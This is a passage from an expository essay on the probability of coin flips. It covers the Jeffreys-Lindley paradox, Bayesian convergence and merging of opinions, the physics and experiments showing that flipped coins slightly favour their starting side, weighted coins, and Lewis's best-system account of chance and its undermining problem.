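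The p-value depends only on z, but the Bayes factor also grows with √n. If z stays fixed, a large enough n makes the flips favour fairness as strongly as we like. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage worked out the first four rows below in a 1963 paper, and Lopes and Polson reproduce them. Every row just reaches significance at the 5% level by the usual approximation.

| Flips | Heads | What the flips favour |
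|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | bias, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 60 | fairness, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 400 | 220 | fairness, by 2.2 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,098 | fairness, by 11.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | fairness, by 108 to 1 |

Jeffreys blamed the fixed threshold. If p could be anywhere from 0 to 1, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the proportion of heads to land within 0.001 of one half. The probability of this is 0.002 under the uniform alternative and 0.95 for a fair coin. He advised adopting whichever hypothesis involves the less remarkable coincidence.

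Jeffreys had met one real case, in astronomy, where a p-value and a Bayes factor pointed in different directions. More than 12,000 observations suggested that the point where Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's was moving faster than Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted. The excess was 3.5 times its standard error, which has a p-value of about 0.0004, but Jeffreys's Bayes factor favoured chance error by about 6 to 1. He asked Fisher about it in 1937. Fisher was inclined to trust the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had attributed the excess to chance, but added that the probability was small enough to claim significance if anyone had a theory that required the excess. Jeffreys replied that they would rarely disagree, and that when they did, both would be a bit doubtful.

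The statistician Jack Good made Jeffreys's point without using priors. In his example, a student names any biased value of p, say 0.57, and 16,700 flips then give 8,517 heads, a proportion of 0.51. The p-value is just under 0.01, so the test rejects fairness at the 1% level. Yet 0.51 is much closer to 0.50 than to 0.57, and the flips favour a fair coin over the student's by more than 10^50 to 1. Whatever value the student names, a long enough series can have the same p-value and still favour fairness over it. The example shows that a small p-value doesn't support every kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the flips favour fairness over a bias of 0.51.

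Frequentists have several replies. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) denies that there is a conflict, because a test at the 5% level allows for rejecting some true hypotheses, and this may be one of those cases. It adds that if the coin is biased, z can't stay fixed, because it grows without limit as the number of flips increases. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013), a defence of Bayesian testing, agrees about z and concludes that the p-value and the Bayes factor will both eventually reject fairness if the coin is biased. This long-run agreement doesn't settle how to interpret a particular set of a million flips.

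A better reply is that testers don't have to use a 5% threshold for every number of flips. Neyman and Pearson's theory lets them demand stronger evidence when a test has plenty of power. With a million flips, a tester who only cares about biases of 0.01 or more can require a deviation of five standard deviations, which a fair coin produces less than once in a million series. The test will still almost certainly detect a coin with p = 0.51. Wagenmakers and Ly accept that this avoids most of the problem. They think the paradox is an objection to Fisher's use of the p-value as a measure of evidence, not to tests as rules for action.

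Aris Spanos, a frequentist whom Robert discusses, responds to the criticism by arguing that a rejection should come with a statement of how large a discrepancy the data warrant. He also argues that Bayes factors wrongly turn a lack of evidence for bias into evidence for fairness. For the million flips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50002 to 0.50198. A frequentist who reports this interval claims only a tiny bias, not that the coin is badly made. Robert objects that someone must still decide which discrepancies matter.

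#### How widely to spread the alternative

The figure of 108 to 1 depends heavily on what "biased" means.

| Alternative to p = 1/2 | What 501,000 heads in a million favour |
|---|---|
| p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | fairness, by 108 to 1 |
| p spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51 | fairness, by 2.2 to 1 |
| p spread evenly from 0.498 to 0.502 | bias, by 2.3 to 1 |
| p = 0.501 | bias, by 7.4 to 1 |

The alternative in the last row was chosen after the flips, so it exaggerates the evidence. Jeffreys saw the spread of the alternative as a correction for this kind of selection. But the priors in the two middle rows are both reasonable for someone who knows how coins are made, and the flips favor fairness under one and bias under the other.

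Because the uniform alternative spreads its probability so widely, a Bayes factor that uses it often misses small biases. In a million flips, it favours the uniform alternative over fairness only if the number of heads is at least about 1,830 away from half. A fair coin produces a difference that large in about 0.03% of series, whereas the 5% test rejects a fair coin in about 5%. But if p is 0.501, the Bayes factor favours fairness 95% of the time, while the test misses the bias 48% of the time. Someone who really holds the uniform alternative shouldn't mind, because it gives hardly any weight to biases as small as 0.001, but someone who suspects a small bias shouldn't use it.

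Maurice Bartlett suggested in 1957 that the spread might shrink as the number of planned flips grows, since people who plan a large experiment are usually looking for a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the alternative would then get closer and closer to fairness, so no amount of data could strongly support a fair coin. People also flip coins many times for other reasons, such as having the money or patience.

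Another proposal, in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022), is to replace the exact value with an interval and use a single prior. For the million flips, a uniform prior then gives near certainty that p is between 0.49 and 0.51, and about even odds that it is between 0.499 and 0.501. A frequentist would have little reason to dispute either result. Wagenmakers and Ly are right that the conflict returns if sceptics and believers in bias have separate priors and the sceptic's is more concentrated around 1/2. But with a single prior, there is no special hypothesis of fairness that the test could reject while the Bayes factor supports it.

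### One number, two readings

The Bayes factor also equals the final amount held by a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and, before each flip, divides all of it between heads and tails in the proportions that Laplace's rule gives. The odds are fair, so the money on the winning side doubles and the rest is lost. For HTHHT, the bettor first puts half on each side and still has 1 unit after the head. The bettor then puts two thirds on heads and one third on tails, so the tail leaves 2/3. The third bet is split evenly, so the total stays at 2/3 after the head. For the fourth flip, the bettor puts three fifths on heads, and the head raises the total to 4/5. For the fifth, the bettor puts two thirds on heads, and the tail leaves 8/15.

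Each flip multiplies the bettor's wealth by twice the probability that Laplace's rule gave to the result. Multiplied together, those probabilities are the probability that the uniform prior gives to the whole sequence. After k heads in n flips, the wealth is therefore

2^n × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, use this formula as a test of fairness. It is exactly the Bayes factor for the uniform alternative against a fair coin. Ten heads leave the bettor with 93 units, 60 heads in 100 with 0.91, and 501,000 in a million with 1/108.

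A frequentist who uses betting tests rejects fairness after the ten heads, because 93 units exceeds the threshold of 20. A Bayesian multiplies the 93 by the prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 999 on the uniform spread, the Bayesian is still 91% confident that the coin is fair. A Bayesian also takes a final wealth of 1/108 as strong support for fairness, while a frequentist may conclude only that the bets were bad. The paradox therefore remains even when both sides accept the same number.

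Frequentists and Bayesians can also disagree about which point in a sequence of flips to use as evidence. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 flips with a probability of heads that slowly approached 1/2. The bettor's wealth peaked at 3,599 units but ended at 3.5. A frequentist may reject fairness based on the peak, because 1/3,599 is a valid p-value. A Bayesian who began with even odds must use the final figure, which gives a 22% credence that the coin is fair.

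In another simulation, p was about 0.63, and the two hypotheses were p = 1/2 and p = 3/4. The likelihood ratio reached around 10^15 in favour of 3/4 and later around 10^15 in favour of 1/2. A Bayesian who considered only these two values would have been practically certain of each in turn, and wrong both times. Shafer and colleagues conclude that we may flip a coin until we have disproved a hypothesis, but shouldn't treat this as proof of its rival unless we know that one of the two is true. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) favours the language of betting for a similar reason, because everyone remembers that a winning bet may have been lucky.

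### Converging on the truth

In the first table, the credences in heads of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 became 0.600, 0.591 and 0.603 after 10,000 flips. A theorem gives conditions for this kind of convergence. Suppose the flips are independent, p stays the same, and a person's prior gives some credence to every interval around the true p, however narrow. Then with probability 1, the person's credence that p lies in any such interval approaches 1 as the flips continue. If the prior also gives some credence to p being exactly 1/2, and the coin is fair, the credence in exact fairness approaches 1 too.

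De Finetti's followers can't put it this way, because they don't believe in a true p. But they can use a related theorem about any claim that the complete infinite record of flips would settle, such as the claim that the limiting relative frequency of heads is 1/2. By this theorem, people who obey the probability axioms and update by Bayes' theorem must be certain beforehand that their credence in the claim will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The usual proof needs the addition rule for infinitely many outcomes, which de Finetti rejected.

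The theorem about the true p does not apply to someone whose prior excludes that value. Suppose a coin is fair, but a person is sure that p is either 0.9 or 0.1 and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.9 by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The person is therefore 99.9% sure that p is 0.9 when heads lead by three, and equally sure that it is 0.1 when tails do. With probability 1, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails forever, so the person never settles on either value and never considers that the coin might be fair.

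For any number of flips, some prior is so concentrated that the flips barely change it, even though it excludes no value of p between 0 and 1. For example, someone who starts with Beta(90,000, 10,000) and sees 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips still has a credence of 0.86 in heads on the next flip. The theorem implies that a person's credence will eventually approach the coin's true bias, but with a sufficiently concentrated prior this would take more flips than anyone could make in a lifetime.

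In the subjectivist version of the theorem, "with probability 1" refers to the person's own probability, so the theorem shows that coherent people are sure they will succeed. Suppose someone starts with the uniform prior and sees the sequence in which each run of heads or tails is twice as long as the last. Their credence in heads would keep moving between about 1/3 and 2/3 for as long as the runs went on, even though they were certain before the first flip that it would settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Gordon Belot calls such certainty a kind of arrogance because, in a sense he defines, people typically aren't that good at finding the truth.

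*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) answers that the worry largely disappears if we take the theorem to describe large but finite numbers of observations. For coins, this means that someone with the uniform prior should be at least about 95% confident that the relative frequency in 10,000 flips will be within 0.01 of p. This is a modest claim, since the frequency could still fall outside that range. It also still assumes that the flips are exchangeable, which the sequence of lengthening runs undermines.

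*Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2024) describes a tradition going back to Peirce that judges methods of inference by whether they would reach the truth across a range of possible situations. By that standard, the version with a true p is more valuable, because it shows that the uniform prior works whatever p is. The "probability 1" in this version is a chance set by the coin's bias rather than a degree of belief, so stating it requires already accepting chances, or some other probability that doesn't depend on belief.

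### When opinions merge

Subjectivists often say that agreement between people can take the place of objectivity. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the main theorem in 1962. Suppose Ann and Bob see the same flips and update by Bayes' theorem, and Bob initially gives positive credence to every claim about the flips that Ann does. Then Ann must be certain that Bob's credences will come arbitrarily close to hers on all questions about the flips at once, including questions about the infinite future. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994: if Ann's prior justifies this certainty, then Bob's prior must meet the positive-credence condition.

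Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* uses coin-like examples that show how strong the condition is. Suppose Ann is certain that p is 1/2, while Bob has a credence of 1/4 that it is 1/2 and 3/4 that it is 1/3. Bob gives some credence to everything Ann thinks possible, so she expects him to come to agree with her. Bob can't expect the same of her, because he thinks p is probably 1/3, and if it is, Ann will still believe it is 1/2 whatever she observes.

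If Bob instead has a uniform prior, which gives no positive probability to a bias of exactly 1/2, the condition fails in the other direction as well. Ann is certain that the limiting relative frequency of heads will be exactly 1/2, and Bob is certain that it won't. No finite record contradicts either of them, so they still disagree after a million flips. Yet if the coin is fair, their credences in heads on the next flip will almost certainly converge. Kalai and Lehrer call this kind of agreement, about any fixed number of coming flips, weak merging. It is enough for betting on those flips, but it does not settle whether the coin is exactly fair.

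Zaffora Blando asks when the credences of people with limited powers of calculation will merge. Their priors must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the prior credence in any finite sequence to any desired precision. Each such prior determines which infinite sequences count as random, roughly those that show every regularity that the prior leads us to expect and that a program could test for. If every sequence that is random by Ann's prior is also random by Bob's, then Ann's prior assigns probability 1 to Bob's credences merging with hers.

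This holds for most of the standard definitions of randomness, including Martin-Löf's. It fails for one very weak definition, under which a random sequence need not obey the strong law of large numbers. The result applies only to people whom Blackwell and Dubins's theorem already covers, because agreeing about randomness in any of the stronger senses guarantees that the theorem's condition is met. It adds that, before the first flip, the two people already accept many of the same claims about how an endless series would behave. Ann, who is sure that p is 1/2, and someone equally sure that it is 1/3 have no random sequences in common, and each expects to disagree with the other for ever.

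## What physics and experiments show about real coins

The standard model takes p and the independence of the flips as given. For a real coin, both depend on how somebody flips it.

### Speed, spin and thin bands

A flipped coin obeys Newton's laws, so its launch determines how it lands. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) summarises the mathematician Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of an idealised flip. Keller's coin has no thickness, turns end over end about a horizontal axis, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand at upward speed u and lands at the same height, it spends 2u/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying that time by the number of turns per second gives the total number of turns. A coin that starts heads up lands heads up if this total is within 0.25 of a whole number, and tails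 up otherwise.

Suppose the coin leaves the hand at 2.45 metres per second, which keeps it in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second it makes ten turns and lands heads, and at 21 it makes ten and a half turns and lands tails. Any spin between 19.5 and 20.5 turns per second gives heads, any between 20.5 and 21.5 gives tails, and so on. On a graph of spin against speed, heads and tails form alternating curved bands, which get thinner as the flips get faster.

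The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard University build a coin-flipping machine. When the machine launches a coin in exactly the same way each time, the coin lands the same way each time, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004). People can't repeat a launch that precisely, but how their launches vary hardly matters when the bands of launch conditions that produce heads or tails are thin. Suppose the number of turns follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is a quarter of a turn, the probability of heads can be as high as 0.69, depending on where the curve is centred. If it is half a turn, the probability can't exceed 0.505, and if it is a whole turn, the probability is within two billionths of 1/2. Keller proved that the probability approaches 1/2 as speed and spin grow without limit.

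This calculation still needs a probability distribution to describe how the launches vary. A frequentist can read the bell curve as how often the flipper produces each launch, and a subjectivist can read it as credences about the next launch. Jaynes (1994), in *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, objected that anyone who looks for a physical probability here only moves it back a step, from the landing to the launch, and then to whatever caused the launch. He was right, but moving it back to the launch lets us derive 1/2 for heads without assuming 1/2 for anything. We only need launches that vary smoothly over several bands, which people with very different flipping habits can all produce.

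### Why a wobbling coin favours its starting side

Few people flip a coin perfectly end over end. The thumb usually also makes it spin a little like a frisbee, and the two motions together make it wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out how this affects the way the coin lands. *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, explains their geometry with arrows.

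We can picture a coin's rotation with two arrows. The first sticks straight out of the face that starts on top, so it points straight up at launch. The second represents the coin's angular momentum. For a spinning wheel, this second arrow lies along the axle, and for a coin in free flight, it keeps the same direction. The face arrow circles around the angular momentum arrow, and the angle between them, ψ, never changes.

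We can split the face arrow into two parts. One part, of length cos ψ, lies along the angular momentum arrow and stays fixed, which raises the tip by cos²ψ. The other part goes round in a circle, raising and lowering the tip by up to sin²ψ. The height of the tip is therefore

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ,

where θ is how far round the circle the arrow has gone. The starting side is up whenever this height is positive. The second term is positive half the time and negative half the time, but the first is never negative, so it tips the balance towards the starting side. If ψ is 60°, the height is 0.25 + 0.75 cos θ, which is negative for only 39% of each circle.

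Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped to test the theory, writes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that the effect seemed counterintuitive because a coin has no memory of which side it started on. The fixed part of the arrow explains the effect. The launch sets this part, and it stays the same during the flight however many times the coin turns.

If the catch is equally likely to come at any point of the circle, the probability that the coin lands on its starting side is

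1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

for ψ between 45° and 90°. This is 0.608 at 60°, 0.510 at 80° and 0.502 at 85°. It is exactly 1/2 only at 90°, which is Keller's flip. Below 45° the coin never turns over at all, although to a spectator it may seem to.

Flipping harder makes the point of the catch less predictable but doesn't change ψ. "I don't care how vigorously you throw it, you can't toss a coin fairly," Diaconis told Science News in 2004. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated from high-speed recordings of 27 flips that ordinary flips land with the starting side up about 51% of the time.

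This estimate came from measured angles and a formula, not from counting landings. Su writes in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 flips to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence. That standard is demanding because 51% of 250,000 flips is ten standard deviations above half. An ordinary 5% test would have 80% power with about 20,000 flips.

### Earlier counts

*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts from several earlier experimenters who flipped coins thousands of times.

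| Flipper | Flips | Result | Standard deviations above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Pearson (1897) | 24,000 | 12,012 tails | 0.2 |
| John Kerrich (1946) | 10,000 | 5,067 heads | 1.3 |
| Janet Larwood (2009), always starting heads up | 20,000 | 10,231 heads | 3.3 |
| Priscilla Ku (2009), always starting tails up | 20,000 | 10,014 tails | 0.2 |

Pearson's and Kerrich's counts agree well with a fair coin, but they can't be used to test for same-side bias because neither man recorded the starting side. If Kerrich had started every flip heads up, a same-side probability of 0.508 would have given him about 80 heads more than half the total, and he got 67 more than half.

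Larwood's flips favoured the starting side and Ku's hardly did. Of their 40,000 flips combined, 20,245 landed on the starting side, about 2.4 standard deviations more than half. The University of California, Berkeley, page that reported the flips called the evidence ambiguous. But the difference between the two results would make sense if Larwood's flips wobbled more than Ku's.

### The largest experiment

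Bartoš and colleagues collected 350,757 flips from 48 people, nearly all of whom co-wrote the paper. Five students and a relative of one of them made 75,036 flips for the students' theses. Another 35 people made 203,440 at coin-flipping "marathons" of up to 12 hours, and seven who answered a call on Twitter made 72,281. The participants used 44 kinds of coin and often swapped them, so that the analysis could separate the coin's effect from the person's.

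Each person flipped in sequences of about 100. They chose the starting side of the first flip at random or by a set rule. On each flip, they caught the coin in the hand and recorded which side landed up. To simplify recording, they started the next flip from that side. If they dropped the coin, they repeated the flip from the same starting side. They also filmed themselves.

The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times (50.8%), nine standard deviations above half. They landed heads 175,421 times (50.0%), 0.1 standard deviations above half. The flips therefore gave clear evidence of a bias toward the starting side and no evidence of a bias toward heads.

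Bartoš and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor by comparing a same-side probability of exactly 1/2 with a narrow prior centred on the predicted 0.51. The flips favoured same-side bias by 1.76 × 10^17 to 1. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 would still have given about 2 × 10^15 to 1, so the strength of the evidence does not depend on the narrow prior. In the test for a bias towards heads, the flips favoured no bias by about 6 to 1.

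This analysis assumed that the same-side probability was equal for everyone, but individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed people and coins to differ, the Bayes factor for an overall same-side bias fell to 2,359. They also repeated both analyses without the four people whose rates exceeded 53%.

| Flips included | Bayes factor if everyone is alike | Bayes factor if people can differ |
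|---|---|---|
| All 350,757 | 1.76 × 10^17 | 2,359 |
| Without the four highest rates | 1.28 × 10^8 | 787 |

The fall is so steep because thousands of flips by one person provide a lot of evidence about that person but much less about people in general. If people can differ, the number of people matters more than the number of flips. The same-side probability varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so an average over 48 people is uncertain by about a quarter of a point. The estimated bias of the average person, 0.98 points, is about four times that uncertainty. The remaining evidence would still raise someone's credence in an overall bias from 0.5 to 0.9996.

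Counting each person equally also suggests a bias towards the starting side. For 38 of the 48 people, the coin landed on the starting side more than half the time. If nobody had a bias, a split at least that favourable to the starting side would happen about once in 30,000 experiments. The theory also implies that nobody should favour the opposite side, and none of the other ten people had a rate as much as two standard deviations below half. According to the formula, the person with a rate of 60.1% would have been flipping at an angle of about 61°, which is a very wobbly flip.

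The bias also shrank as people flipped more. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it fell from about 1.5 percentage points to almost zero over 10,000 flips, which took about ten hours. People may have learned to flip with less wobble, or they may have become tired or inattentive. The researchers looked for this trend only after a reviewer suggested it, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. If it is real, the overall figure of 50.8% understates the bias of someone who flips coins only occasionally.

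#### What the experiment leaves open

The flippers knew the hypothesis, and most had an interest in the paper. Some could have influenced how the coins landed, perhaps unintentionally. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the result came so close to the prediction, but one would also expect close agreement if flippers knew the prediction and leaned towards it. An audit of the videos confirmed that people had made the flips they reported, but it could not rule out influence. The researchers suggest hiding the purpose from future participants.

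The videos were also too poor to measure wobble, so the experiment supports the predicted bias more directly than the explanation for it. A. McGaw, who ran an informal replication, noticed that the people with the most extreme results had visibly worse technique, which fits the theory. In McGaw's replication, 820 participants flipped a coin ten times each, and it landed on the starting side 4,171 times, or 50.9%. That agrees with the larger experiment but is only 1.6 standard deviations above half, so it would not be convincing alone.

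### Starting where the last flip landed

Each flip started from the side the last one had landed on, so a same-side landing repeated the previous result, except on the first flip of a sequence. A head therefore made another head slightly more likely. The flips had the right proportion of heads for a fair coin but were not quite independent. This is a much milder form of the fault in the machine that alternates between heads and tails.

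The dependence between flips fades quickly. If each flip repeats the last with probability 0.508, flips two apart match with probability 0.508² + 0.492², or about 0.5001. Someone who counted only heads would never detect this bias, however many flips they recorded. The dependence also violates von Mises's rule for collectives, because selecting only the flips that come right after a head is permitted and would raise the limiting frequency of heads from 0.5 to 0.508.

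With the same coin and the same thumb, a different rule for the starting side would have produced a different kind of sequence.

| Starting side | Probability of heads on each flip | Are the flips independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.508 | yes |
| Chosen at random for every flip | 0.5 | yes |
| The side that landed up last, after a random first start | 0.5 | no |

Only the second of these procedures is fair in the sense of the standard model.

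### Weighted coins

Many textbook problems involve a coin whose weight makes it land heads more often. Gelman and Nolan (2002), in *You Can Load a Die, But You Can't Bias a Coin*, wrote that everyone talks about such coins but nobody has come across one. Gelman (2014), in *No, I didn't say that!*, repeated the point after a *New York Times* article used a weighted coin to explain statistics. With practice, a person can throw a coin so that it generally lands on a chosen side, but weighting the coin makes no appreciable difference.

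Jaynes gave a mechanical reason why weighting a coin should not bias a flip caught in the hand. If one face is made heavier, the centre of gravity moves along the coin's axis towards that face. Gravity acts through the centre of gravity, so it can't twist the coin around that point, and the coin is still symmetrical about its axis. It therefore tumbles through the air just as an ordinary coin does. If the flipper catches it in a flat hand, the flight alone determines which side is up.

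A coin that lands on a table can bounce or spin, and then the distribution of its weight can affect which side lands up. Jaynes tested this with a pickle jar lid, whose centre of gravity is close to its flat face. He called the hollow side heads, threw the lid about six feet up and let it fall on a linoleum floor.

| Method | Throws | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads up throughout the flight | 100 | 99 |
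| Tails up throughout the flight | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on its edge on the floor before falling over | 100 | 0 |
| Turning end over end | 100 | 54 |

The thrower controlled the result in the first two rows, and the weight controlled it in the third. The spinning lid always fell with its heavier side up. A talk on spun pennies for Gathering 4 Gardner, a recreational mathematics organisation, also concludes that the heavier side should end up on top. The last row is weaker evidence that weighting doesn't bias a caught coin, since 54 heads in 100 throws is compatible with any probability from about 0.44 to 0.64. That claim rests on the mechanics instead.

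The 44 kinds of coin in the large experiment had different designs on their faces, and Bartoš and colleagues found moderate evidence that the probability of heads did not differ between the kinds. But nobody had deliberately weighted these coins. Bending a coin changes its shape, and Bartoš and colleagues exempt bent coins from the claim that a coin can't be biased.

### Fairness as a property of a procedure

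The statistician Harald Cramér wrote in 1946 that the probabilities of a die's faces are physical constants of the die, in the same sense as its size and weight. Jaynes's jar lid is a good argument against saying this about coins. Its frequency of heads went from 0 to 0.54 to 0.99 as the way of throwing it changed, while its mass and shape stayed the same. If the lid had a probability of heads, that probability depended on how it was thrown.

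Mahadevan and Yong make a similar point by asking how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have answered at once that the thickness should be 0.354 times the diameter. This is correct if all orientations in space are equally likely. But a coin flipping end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, and its thickness would have to be 0.577 times the diameter. The correct thickness therefore depends on how the coin is flipped, which the question doesn't specify.

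The lid and the thick coin support Lewis's view that "the coin is fair" describes the whole arrangement, not just the coin. The reference class problem therefore matters in practice, since Larwood's flips and Ku's may have had different probabilities.

Jaynes went further and concluded that physical probabilities do not exist. He argued that anyone who believes in them has to define a fair toss, and can do so only by requiring a certain frequency of heads, which is circular. The theory of wobble provides a partial answer to this objection. We can describe a fast flip at 90°, caught in the hand, without mentioning frequencies, and then derive a probability of 1/2 from the mechanics. The derivation doesn't presuppose that value, but it still relies on probability because it assumes that launches vary smoothly.

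People can also make a toss fair without improving their technique. If the same-side probability is s and the starting side is heads half the time, the probability of heads is

s/2 + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2,

whatever s is. This works even for the person who landed on the starting side 60.1% of the time. But choosing the starting side at random requires another fair device, such as a second coin. Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when the stakes are high. Someone who could see it and bet a dollar at even odds on each of 1,000 flips would win about $16 on average, which is more than a casino expects from a skilled blackjack player on comparable bets and less than it expects from roulette.

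### Learning the starting side

Suppose you accept that a flipped coin lands on its starting side with probability 0.508, and a referee picks the starting side at random. Before you see the starting side, your probability of heads is 1/2. After you see that it is heads, your probability is 0.508.

A frequentist describes this as a move from one series of flips to another. Half of all the referee's flips land heads, compared with 50.8% of those that start heads up. Seeing that the coin starts heads up lets you use the narrower series, but both figures remain correct, and each describes a series of flips rather than this particular one.

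To a subjectivist, learning the starting side updates your credence in heads. Before you knew it, you gave each starting side a credence of 1/2, so your credence in heads was 0.5 × 0.508 + 0.5 × 0.492 = 0.5. If you then see that the coin starts heads up, your credence in heads rises to 0.508. Someone who didn't see the coin should still have a credence of 1/2, even if you both agree about the physics.

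Jaynes applied his symmetry argument to this case too, saying that heads must have a probability of 1/2 if you know that the coin is symmetrical but not which side starts up. He went too far in adding that this holds regardless of the frequencies in earlier flips. If the referee's last 1,000 flips had given 900 heads, you would have good reason to suspect that the referee makes the coin wobble and usually starts it heads up. You would then have more reason to expect heads than tails, even if the coin were perfect.

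More information would change the figure again. If you learned that the flipper was the person with the 60.1% rate, you would raise it well above 0.508, though perhaps not to 0.601, since that rate came from only 2,800 flips and may have fallen with practice. If you could measure the coin's speed, spin and wobble at launch and knew when it would be caught, you could predict how it would land. A frequentist can assign each of these figures to a different series of flips, and a subjectivist can assign each to a person with different information. People who believe in chance have the harder task of saying which figure, if any, was the coin's chance of landing heads.

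## Whether the complete record of flips could settle the chance

One obstacle to finding a coin's chance of heads is that nobody sees more than a small share of its possible flips. Suppose someone had an endless, ordered list of every flip there will ever be. On the usual view of chance, even this list would not entail a value for the chance of heads.

Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, point out that the standard law for a fair coin (p = 1/2) permits every infinite sequence, including all heads. The law for p = 0.6, or for any other value strictly between 0 and 1, permits exactly the same sequences, so even a complete record of flips would not rule out any of these values. By contrast, changing the gravitational constant in Newton's deterministic theory changes how the planets must move, so a complete record of their motions would rule out the wrong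 values.

Someone who believes in chance can reply that if the limiting frequency is 1/2, every other value of p gives that result a probability of zero. This is excellent evidence, but it depends on assuming that the record is not one of the exceptions. Barrett and Chen call worlds with exceptional records "maverick worlds". If a fair coin landed heads on every flip, someone with the complete record would conclude that p was 1, and no further flips could correct the mistake.

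*The New Principle* (2006) gives the example of a world whose whole history is 100 coin flips, about half of them heads, in a jumbled order. It seems that the chance of heads could have been 1/2 or 1/3. A record with 50 heads is about 360 times as probable if the chance was 1/2 as if it was 1/3, but that does not make 1/3 impossible. Anyone who finds this convincing thinks of chance as a fact over and above the events, a view David Lewis did not hold.

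### Chance as part of the best summary

Lewis held that two worlds with all the same particular events have the same laws and chances. Philosophers call this Humean supervenience, after David Hume. On Lewis's best-system account, the laws of a world are the statements in the best summary of everything that happens in it. A good summary is simple, informative, and a good fit to the events, where fit is the probability it assigns to the actual history. A list of a million results is informative but very long. "Each flip independently has a 1/2 chance of heads" is short and still a useful guide to the results. If the best summary includes that statement, the chance of heads is 1/2, and no further fact is needed to make it so.

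On this account the complete record does fix the chance, though not always at the relative frequency. Belot, in *That Does Not Compute*, describes two ways in which Lewis departed from frequentism. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the best summary is a rule that predicts every result, so each flip has a chance of 0 or 1. And if the frequency is a messy number close to 1/2, the chance may still be 1/2, because that gives a simpler summary. For example, 500,200 heads in a million flips are only 1.08 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.5002 as if it is 1/2. With the same frequency in a trillion flips, however, the record would be more than 10^34,000 times as probable if the chance is 0.5002, and a small gain in simplicity could hardly outweigh that.

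The summary covers all events, not just one coin's flips. A coin that somebody flips once and then loses can have a 1/2 chance of heads because of how other coins behave when people flip them. Finite frequentists can say this only if they count those other flips too. But Lewis has to accept that chances depend partly on our standards of simplicity, because he uses those standards to rank summaries.

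### Undermining in a world of ten flips

Lewis also thought that chance should guide belief, and he stated the connection as the Principal Principle. If Cr is a reasonable person's initial credence, before any evidence, then

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only through A's chance. The results of earlier flips are admissible, while a witness's report of how this flip landed is not. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) points out that Lewis offered this as a heuristic with examples, not as a precise definition.

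Bayesians who believe in chance rely on the principle whenever they update on flips. To compare p = 0.6 with p = 1/2, they need their credence in HTHHT supposing that the chance of heads is 0.6. They use 0.035, the chance of that sequence. The probability axioms do not require this, so someone who disregarded known chances could still be coherent.

The principle turned out to contradict Lewis's own account of chance. *Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer 2024) presents the problem using worlds that contain only n flips. Suppose n is 10, the flips are independent, and the chance of heads on each flip is the overall frequency of heads. If seven flips land heads, the chance of heads on each was 0.7.

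Suppose the chance of heads is 1/2. Then the chance of ten heads is 1/1,024, so by the Principal Principle your credence in ten heads, given that the chance of heads is 1/2, should be 1/1,024. But in this world the chance of heads is 1/2 only if exactly five flips land heads, and ten heads would make it 1. The same conditional credence must therefore be 0, which contradicts the value the Principle gives.

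Suppose the proportion of heads in the complete record of ten flips settles the chance of heads. Philosophers say that a record of ten heads would then undermine a chance of 1/2. Most of the possible records would also undermine it, since only 252 of the 1,024 sequences contain exactly five heads. A chance of 1/2 therefore implies a probability of about 75% that the chance is some other value.

A looser rule reduces the conflict without removing it. If four, five or six heads in ten flips all make the chance 1/2, that chance still implies a 34% probability of a history that would make the chance something else. The same problem arises with radioactive decay, which was Lewis's example. Whatever half-life best summarises all the decays of some kind of atom, there is a small chance of a pattern of decays that a different half-life would summarise better. Lewis called the problem the "big, bad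 bug" in his philosophy.

People who regard chance as a fact beyond the record of flips do not have this problem, because for them ten heads do not change what the chance was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can keep the Principal Principle as it is.

### The New Principle

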